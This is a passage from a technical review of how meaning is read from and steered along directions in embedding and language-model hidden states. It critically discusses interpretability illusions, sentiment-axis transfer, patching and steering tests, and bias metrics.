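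Two annotators who didn't know how the sentences had been chosen looked for patterns in each set of ten. Both found one in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of the sets from random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear theme among a direction's top sentences is therefore almost no evidence that the direction is special. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the datasets.

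A short calculation shows how one direction can have several themes. Suppose the sentence vectors in a dataset follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The sentences that score $s$ on axis $a$ then have the average vector

$$\mu + \frac{s - a\cdot\mu}{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\; \Sigma a$$

The top sentences differ from the rest along $\Sigma a$, which depends on the dataset as well as the axis. Let $a = (1, 1)$, with songs on the first coordinate and dates on the second. In a dataset where songs have a variance of 9 and dates a variance of 1, the top sentences differ from the others along (9, 1), so they are mostly about songs. If the variances are swapped, they differ along (1, 9) and are mostly about dates. These two directions are 77 degrees apart, even though both datasets use the same axis.

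Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to datasets occupying separate regions of BERT's space, similar sentences lying close together in that space, and people's readiness to see patterns. They don't conclude that every direction is meaningless. They divided each dataset into fifths by score and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. In any one dataset, it did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four datasets, but that is about 25 times what we would expect if the datasets were unrelated. Testing on several datasets thus separates a few general directions from many local ones, and using the whole range of scores avoids relying on ten extreme sentences.

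The result applies less directly to axes with chosen poles, because the seed words or texts are evidence about the axis's meaning. But it weakens any validation done by reading only the top-ranked items in a single corpus.

### Separating two groups versus sharing a direction

A classifier that works in several domains proves only linear separability, which means that some flat boundary divides the two groups. For the domains to share an axis, the concept must have a constant direction, so that changing it moves every vector the same way. Sonthalia and colleagues draw this distinction in their study of number concepts in image models.

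Suppose good film reviews average (1, 0) and bad ones (−1, 0), while good kettle reviews average (0, 1) and bad ones (0, −1), with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each coordinate. A classifier that adds the two coordinates and checks the sign gets nearly every review right. But the difference between the good and bad averages is (2, 0) for films and (0, 2) for kettles. These vectors are perpendicular, so an axis computed from film reviews alone would sort kettle reviews no better than chance. Adding the film difference to an average bad kettle review moves it from (0, −1) to (2, −1). The classifier labels that point positive, even though no good kettle review is near it.

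If $D$ domains have perpendicular difference vectors of equal length, the sum of those vectors has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{D}$ with each of them. For ten domains the cosine is 0.32, which is enough to classify reviews in all ten well if the reviews are tightly grouped. High accuracy after training on every domain is therefore poor evidence that the domains share a direction. To test for a shared direction, the analyst has to compute the axis in one domain and test it in another.

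Sonthalia and colleagues did this with images. Across all ten concepts they tested, directions matched better than chance in 99.1% of cases within one kind of image and 52.2% between kinds. Directions that match better than chance can still be quite different. In a CLIP model, which learns from images paired with captions, every comparison for the step from two to three was significant, but individual differences had cosines of only 0.08 to 0.29 with the direction from another kind of image, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within a kind. Dividing the first figures by the second roughly corrects for noise in the individual differences, and implies cosines of about 0.15 to 0.4 between the average directions. Directions did transfer as classifiers in models where they were more consistent. But the test estimated a new midpoint for each kind of image from five examples per class, so an axis that points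 the right way in a new domain can still need a new midpoint.

Diverging differences don't always mean that a model represents the concept separately in each domain. Suppose a text's vector is a sum of effects $e_j$, one for each attribute it has. The difference between the averages of positive and negative texts is then

$$d = e_{\text{sentiment}} + \sum_{j}\left(p_j^{+} - p_j^{-}\right) e_j$$

where $p_j^{+}$ and $p_j^{-}$ are the shares of positive and negative texts with attribute $j$. If 70% of positive tweets but 20% of negative ones contain an exclamation mark, half of the exclamation effect ends up in the sentiment axis for tweets. In newspaper reviews, where hardly anyone uses exclamation marks, it doesn't. The axes differ although the effect of sentiment is identical.

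*ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) controls for co-occurrence by estimating the effects of 256 visual concepts together in one regression. In an image-text model, this reduced the typical overlap between concept directions from 0.171 to 0.111, so co-occurrence accounted for some of the overlap but not most. The regression can control only for attributes that someone has labelled. Plain differences of averages were also better than the regression at detecting whether a concept was present, because correlated clues help with prediction.

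### Sentiment in new tones, topics and genres

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) reported in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that one direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of tasks. Recent work supports a shared direction but suggests that it captures sentiment much less completely.

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write texts about 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation. Each event has a positive and a negative version in four tones and for four audiences, which makes 3,536 texts. Because the two versions share an event, a tone and an audience, most of the confounding in the formula above should cancel. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average differences between positive and negative versions for tone and for audience had median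 cosines of 0.95 to 0.98 with the shared sentiment direction. But that direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference, so the angle between them was about 57 to 65 degrees.

Both figures can be right because averaging removes whatever varies from text to text, so the shared axis summarizes many texts well but describes any single text only roughly. After Du and colleagues removed the shared direction, they could still use what was left to predict the tone or audience better than with shuffled labels. The change in a model's embedding from negative to positive therefore depends partly on whether the text is formal, casual or written for a child.

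In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tested whether a sentiment axis from one dataset matches axes from others. In two small Qwen models, they computed directions for eight emotions from one dataset and subtracted the average of the four negative directions from the average of the four positive ones. The resulting axis had a cosine similarity of only 0.08–0.17 with a sentiment axis from tweets. This rose to 0.66–0.72 after they removed the main component of emotionally neutral text, which accounted for over 99% of that text's variance. The similarity with an axis from film reviews rose from 0.04–0.23 to 0.55–0.60.

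Classifiers using the eight emotion scores predicted the sentiment of tweets with 89% to 91% accuracy when the scores came from the original directions, and did only slightly worse with the cleaned-up directions. Separability and alignment thus did not vary together in real data, much as in the kettle example.

Khan and colleagues also trained classifiers on both the emotion scores and the model's preference for answering "positive" or "negative", then applied them unchanged to 20,000 Amazon reviews. The table shows how many percentage points the emotion scores added over the model's preference alone.

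| Training text | Model parameters | Gain on the same kind of text | Gain on Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.5 billion | +1.04 | +1.58 |
| Film reviews | 3 billion | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Tweets | 0.5 billion | +6.26 | +0.52 |
| Tweets | 3 billion | +1.55 | −0.30 |

What the classifiers learned from film reviews carried over to product reviews, although in the larger model they learned little from film reviews in the first place. Most of what they learned from tweets did not carry over.

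How well an axis carries over also depends on the topic. *TOPol* (2025) measured how similar 543 axes from 14 topics were to a reference sentiment direction, and used a classifier to measure how much sentiment changed along each axis. The correlation between the two measures was 0.243, so similarity to the reference explained less than 6% of the variation in sentiment change. Six topics had a clear positive correlation, one had a negative one and seven had none. An analyst who labelled these axes by their cosine with a known sentiment axis would often be wrong.

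*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) is more optimistic. Radwan averages about 50 short stories for each of nine emotions and takes the main direction of variation among the nine averages. Applied to film reviews in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this axis ranked a random positive review above a random negative one 77% of the time, which Radwan reports as 93% of supervised performance. That implies a supervised figure of about 83%, but Khan and colleagues reached 96% on film reviews by training on the full hidden states of a model one-sixteenth the size. Radwan's method also worked for images, audio and brain recordings. This is useful evidence that the method transfers, but because it computes a new axis in each system, it doesn't show that any one direction carries over.

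### Other languages and other prompts

Evidence across languages is encouraging. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found similar emotion subspaces in Llama 3.1 across eight datasets, several languages and different writing styles. A shared subspace is a weaker result than a shared axis, because two perpendicular axes can lie in the same plane. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found that the relations among emotion vectors can hold across sources even when the individual directions differ. An analyst would then have to align the two sets of vectors before using an axis from one source on texts from another.

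Averaging word vectors fails to capture negation, but language models have a direction for it. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) computed this direction from English examples, then added it to or removed it from hidden states in four languages. Adding it reversed the polarity in 48% to 100% of cases, and removing it did so in 77% to 99%, depending on the model and language. In three of the models, every rate for the languages other than English was at least 88%.

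Rewording a prompt slightly can disrupt an axis more than changing the subject does. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) located a race subspace in two small language models making university admissions decisions. Removing the differences between applicants within that subspace reduced racial bias, and the same subspace also worked for hiring decisions. But the method could fail even on admissions when the researchers changed the prompt template or stated the applicant's race explicitly.

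## Whether a language model uses the axis

An axis can carry over to new topics, genres and languages even if the model never uses it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that shows how. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output as

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

An analyst can read $x$ perfectly from either the first or the third value, but only the third affects the output, because the network multiplies the first by zero. No projection or classifier could reveal this difference.

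To find it, researchers change the hidden state and observe the output. For an axis $a$ of length 1, there are three common interventions:

$$\text{ablation: } h - (h \cdot a)\,a \qquad \text{patching: } h + (h_{\text{source}} \cdot a - h \cdot a)\,a \qquad \text{steering: } h + s\,a$$

Ablation subtracts the component along the axis, as in debiasing by projection, while patching replaces that component with the one from another input. The table shows the effect of all three interventions on the tiny network when $x = 1$, for which the normal output is 1.

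| Hidden value | Reveals $x$? | Output after ablation | Output after patching from $x = 5$ | Output after steering by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | No | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Third | Yes | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Steering along the second value triples the output, although that value is always zero in normal use. Successful steering therefore shows that a model can respond to a direction, but not that it normally does. Ablation and patching are better tests of normal use. Zero is often not neutral, however, so ablation may move the model to an unusual position on the axis. Patching only inserts positions that a real input produced, though it can mislead in another way.

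### The sentiment neuron

An early causal test of a sentiment axis involved a single unit of a network, which is an axis along one coordinate. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 hidden units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. They later trained a sentiment classifier on the hidden units, with a penalty that favours using few of them, and one unit stood out. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

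They conclude that this one number contains almost everything the network retains about sentiment. The comparison doesn't establish that, because the other 4,095 units might do nearly as well without it. A classifier trained on only those units would have settled the question.

The causal evidence comes from a steering test in which the unit was fixed at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews, and the reviews came out positive or negative to match. The steering was imperfect, since some of the negative reviews included positive sentences, such as "Great little item." The test produced sample reviews but no measured success rate.

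### One sentiment direction from five methods

Tigges and colleagues tested a sentiment direction much more thoroughly, in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They took the hidden states at the adjective in template reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and used five methods to find the direction. Three are standard: the difference of averages, PCA and a linear classifier. The fourth, k-means, sorts the vectors into two clusters without using labels and takes the line between the cluster centres. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), also uses the model's output, adjusting a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the model's answer as much as possible.

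In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosines of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another and at most 0.024 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues interpret them as noisy approximations of the same direction. The table shows how often patching along each direction reversed Pythia-1.4b's predicted sentiment, at the best layer for each method.

| Method | Template reviews reversed | Real film reviews reversed |
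|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Linear classifier | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

All five directions did far better than a random one, so each contains something the model uses. But on real reviews, DAS reversed three times as many predictions as the next best method. Together with the cosines, these results suggest that fairly similar axes can have very different effects, though the comparison is inexact because the cosines come from a different model.

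DAS could be better because it finds the direction that later layers use, which the other methods only approximate, or because it searches for anything that changes the output, including routes the model doesn't normally use. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility. The DAS direction was found using templates and still worked on real reviews, which makes simple overfitting unlikely but doesn't rule out such a route.

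The direction also tracks more than the sentiment of individual words. In "Don't doubt it", the hidden state at "doubt" starts on the negative side and moves to the positive side in later layers. The hidden state switched sides in 78% to 100% of 27 such examples, depending on the method.

### Sentiment in the commas

For the ablation test, Tigges and colleagues used film reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Deleting the DAS direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy to 62%, while deleting random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. Guessing would get 50% right, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. The remaining 12 points mean that the model has some other way to identify sentiment.

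Deleting the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the full effect. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must be storing information there about the preceding words. When Tigges and colleagues replaced the whole hidden state at each comma with that of an average comma, accuracy fell by 19 points. The direction therefore seems to contain nearly everything about sentiment that the model takes from commas.

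They also tested this with stories in which one character loves parties, another hates them, and the model has to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. Patching the phrases about parties but not their commas reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, patching only the commas reduced it by 37%, and patching both reduced it by 75%. In a version with full stops and 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the full stops had 1.15 times the effect of the phrases themselves. An analyst who scores only the emotional words can therefore miss much of the information the model later uses.

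### The null-space argument

Steering now works for a wide range of concepts. For example, Scherbakov and colleagues used their concept vectors to suppress harmful answers during jailbreak attacks without increasing refusals of harmless requests. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that such successes don't show that a vector represents the concept, because infinitely many other vectors would work equally well.

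Their argument starts from a linear approximation. A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, before choosing the next one. For small changes, steering with strength $\alpha$ changes the logits by about $\alpha J v$, where the Jacobian $J$ is a table of how sensitive each logit is to each coordinate of the hidden state. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then

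$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

and $v + v_0$ steers exactly as $v$ does. The set of all such $v_0$ is the null space of $J$. In the tiny network, it includes every vector along the first hidden value.

The algebra is correct, but it requires a null space that contains more than the zero vector. A matrix with more columns than rows always has one, but a language model's Jacobian has far more rows than columns, because the vocabulary has at least tens of thousands of tokens and the hidden state only a few thousand coordinates. Its null space contains a nonzero vector only if some of its columns are linear combinations of others, and nothing guarantees this. Makelov and colleagues looked for a subspace of GPT-2 small's hidden states after layer 8 that has no effect on any later component, and found none.

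Venkatesh and Kurapath rely in practice on a weaker claim, that most directions have very little effect. This is plausible, but their evidence is a count of the directions in which hidden states from 200 prompts vary noticeably, about 60 in Llama and 130 in Qwen. They don't measure the effect of each direction from the Jacobian. Directions in which hidden states don't vary can still have a large effect, as the second value in the tiny network does. The sample size also limits the count. If each prompt contributes one vector, 200 vectors vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would show no variation even if the model used them. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the two kinds of null space coincide.

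Their own logit measurements are strong evidence against a large null space. They added a random vector to each steering vector, perpendicular to it and of the same length. If almost all directions were nearly null, this would barely have changed the logits. In Qwen, it changed them 85% to 105% as much as the original steering had, and in Llama, 54% to 84% as much.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise the ratio

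$$R = \frac{\|\ell(v) - \ell(v + v_\perp)\|}{\|\ell(v) - \ell(v_{\text{rand}})\|}$$

where $\ell$ stands for the logits and all three vectors have the same length. Because $R$ was always below 1, they conclude that perpendicular additions are unusually harmless. But $v + v_\perp$ lies at a distance of $\|v\|$ from $v$, while an unrelated random vector lies about $\sqrt{2}\,\|v\|$ away. If the logits were equally sensitive to every direction, $R$ would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. In Qwen it ranged from 0.67 to 0.73. In Llama it was 0.47 to 0.68, mostly because the steering vector moved the logits more than a random vector did. That makes the steering vector look special, not interchangeable.

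### Do perturbed vectors steer alike?

The main experiment measured traits in the generated text instead of logits. Venkatesh and Kurapath computed steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They added random perpendicular vectors and used classifiers to score the output. They report differences as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. The average $d$ was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

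These numbers are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the length of the steering vector or the effect size of steering compared with no steering. The random vectors in this experiment have length 1, so adding one to a steering vector of length 10 would turn it by less than 6 degrees. And if steering changed the trait scores by only 0.2 standard deviations, almost any two vectors would look equivalent.

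We would expect this result even with long perturbations and strong steering if exactly one direction mattered for each trait. Suppose politeness depends only on the projection onto a single direction $q$. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016, with $q$. If the steering vector has a cosine of 0.3 with $q$, adding an equally long random vector changes its effect on politeness by only about 5%. The test therefore can't distinguish a model with one politeness direction from a model with thousands.

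It does support a more modest version of their claim. A vector can steer well even if much of it is irrelevant to the trait, so successful steering doesn't show that the vector equals $q$. Correlated concepts add to the ambiguity. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that steering along one axis also shifts a model's ratings on other axes, in proportion to their cosine with the steered axis.

Venkatesh and Kurapath report that two sentiment vectors for Llama steer alike ($d$ = 0.19) despite pointing in what they describe as nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.54). One vector is the difference of averages, and the other is the first principal component of the hidden states.

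However, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and they don't mention a rule for choosing it. The angle between the two vectors is 123 degrees with one sign and 57 degrees with the other. The sign also matters for steering, because reversing a vector roughly reverses its effect. They compared ten such pairs, one for each trait and model. If the difference of averages steered strongly, its trait scores should have differed clearly from those of any principal component that had the wrong sign or was unrelated to the trait. With arbitrary signs, several of the ten pairs should have shown such a difference, but the largest $d$ was 0.25. The most likely explanation is that neither kind of vector changed the trait scores much. Steering with the first vector reversed would have been a good check, because a measure that gives the same result for $v$ and $-v$ isn't detecting steering.

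Another of their experiments, with prompts from several settings, gave Cohen's $d$ values of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute these values to greater variance in the classifiers' scores. But Cohen's $d$ divides the difference in means by the standard deviation, so greater variance should normally make it smaller.

### A patch through a dormant pathway

Patching can also give the right output for the wrong reason. In the tiny network, patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two hidden values, adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to the hidden values $(1, 0, 1)$. This gives $(3, 2, 1)$, for an output of $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching the third value gives the same output, but the combined direction doesn't include that value.

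The patched direction combines a value that differs between inputs but doesn't affect the output with one that can affect the output but is the same for every input. Patching along this direction uses the difference in the first value to change the second, which changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the network normally computes its output in another way.

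Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, which can complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. The model does this using information about which name came first. They used DAS to look for this information in the hidden state after layer 8 and inside that layer's MLP, a small network with 3,072 internal values that the model compresses to 768 before adding them to the hidden state. The compression discards at least 2,304 dimensions, so changes in those dimensions can't affect the output.

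The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Patch | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its discarded part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
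| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the model discards, and patching the whole MLP had no useful effect. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. In the hidden state, the effect hardly depended on the disconnected part, which they defined as the part with no effect on the three attention components that mainly copy the name.

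### The published reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" and argue that the phenomenon is an ordinary fact about representations spread over many dimensions. They point out that the third value in the tiny network, which everyone agrees is the real route, fails the same test. Removing the ineffective part of $(0, 0, 1)$ leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. By their calculation, patching along this direction from $x = 5$ changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

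This calculation leaves the shortened vector at its reduced length, but patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling to length 1 would make the loss even larger, but it removes the loss completely. The hidden values become $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is $3.2 + 1.8 = 5$. The third value therefore passes the test, but so does the illusory direction, because the network has only one output and removing the ineffective part always leaves a multiple of $(0, 2, 1)$. The example helps explain the dormant pathway but can't show whether the test detects it. GPT-2 is a better case because the MLP's compressed output has 768 dimensions.

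Their objections to the evidence from GPT-2 are stronger. The patch in the MLP changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also note that the preference measure can be misleading, because it falls by about 50% when the probability of the correct name only drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 initially favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that preference, which is measured in log odds, would reduce it to roughly 6 to 1, a real effect that usually doesn't change the answer.

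In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues tried to change the facts GPT-2 XL gives, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it could have learned only to produce one answer. This is a good criticism of the experiment as a way to find where a model stores facts, but it is less damaging to the claim that a successful patch can be misleading.

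The two teams agree more about practice than their titles suggest. Both found a strong direction for name order in the hidden state and almost nothing in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the hidden state, because everything the model computes at a token passes through it. They also recommend checking any direction with further experiments. Analysts usually compute semantic axes in hidden states, where the illusion is less of a risk than inside an MLP. It is also less of a risk for a difference of averages than for methods like DAS, which search for an effect.

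### Detection and steering

If the best axis for reading a concept were also the best one for changing it, analysts could use one test in place of the other. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared many methods on both tasks in Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts for each layer they studied. For detection, a method had to identify texts that contained the concept. The negative examples included texts that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, another language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the final score was the harmonic mean:

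$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

A low score on any one measure pulls this mean down sharply. An answer that scores 2 for the concept and 2 for fluency but 0 for relevance gets 0 overall, so forcing the concept into the text doesn't help if the answer becomes irrelevant or garbled.

Simple methods such as the difference of averages were among the best at detection, but asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by finetuning the model. The only method on hidden states that could compete with these was one Wu and colleagues trained jointly for detection and steering. An axis that is excellent for detecting a concept can therefore be mediocre for steering the model.

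The training data could be part of the reason. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma models wrote the negative ones, so the difference of averages also contains differences between their styles. Those differences would help tell positive examples from ordinary negative ones but would help little with steering. GPT-4o mini also wrote the harder negative examples, which limits this advantage.

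Sparse autoencoders did poorly on both tasks. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions without labels, so that adding a few of them together approximates any hidden state. Analysts must then work out what each direction means. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that bad labels for the directions caused much of the problem. They matched the directions to tags that users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each direction. The selected directions steered almost as well as finetuning, but not as well as prompting.

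Part of this improvement comes from first discarding directions that score badly on a measure of likely steering ability. But directions chosen only for how well they matched a tag were also surprisingly good at producing text on that subject. A direction's success at detecting a subject is therefore evidence that it will steer the model towards that subject, though the best detector may not be the best steering vector.

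### Bias in embeddings and bias in software

Static embeddings have no later layers, but other software can use them as input. Researchers who measure gender bias in an embedding often assume that reducing it will make such software fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested this assumption on hundreds of models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings, made them more or less biased, and used each version in software for one of two tasks.

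One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming." The software is biased if it makes more mistakes when the correct answer goes against a stereotype. The other was to detect hate speech, in English and Spanish, where bias means that accuracy depends on which group a message targets. For every version, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the WEAT score of the embedding with the difference in precision or recall between groups. (Precision is the share of the software's positive labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds.)

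| Task | Relationship between WEAT and bias in the software |
|---|---|
| Pronouns, word2vec | Moderate positive correlation |
| Pronouns, fastText | No significant correlation |
| English hate speech, recall | Positive when they altered the trained embedding, negative when they altered the training text |
| English hate speech, precision | None |
| Spanish hate speech, women | No positive correlation, negative for precision with fastText |
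| Spanish hate speech, migrants | No consistent pattern |

The one clear success is the easiest case, because the pronoun test and WEAT both use common words for careers. Moving words for women closer to "farmer" directly helps the software connect "she" with a farmer. The link is much less direct for hate speech, because the software learns which directions in the embedding to use, and nothing requires it to use the one that WEAT measures.

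The Spanish results are weaker evidence than the English ones, because the study used fewer versions of the Spanish embeddings and their bias scores were close together. All the tasks involved classification, so the study doesn't show how bias in an embedding affects software that writes text. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider WEAT a good way to describe bias in human writing, but for software they recommend measuring the difference in errors directly.
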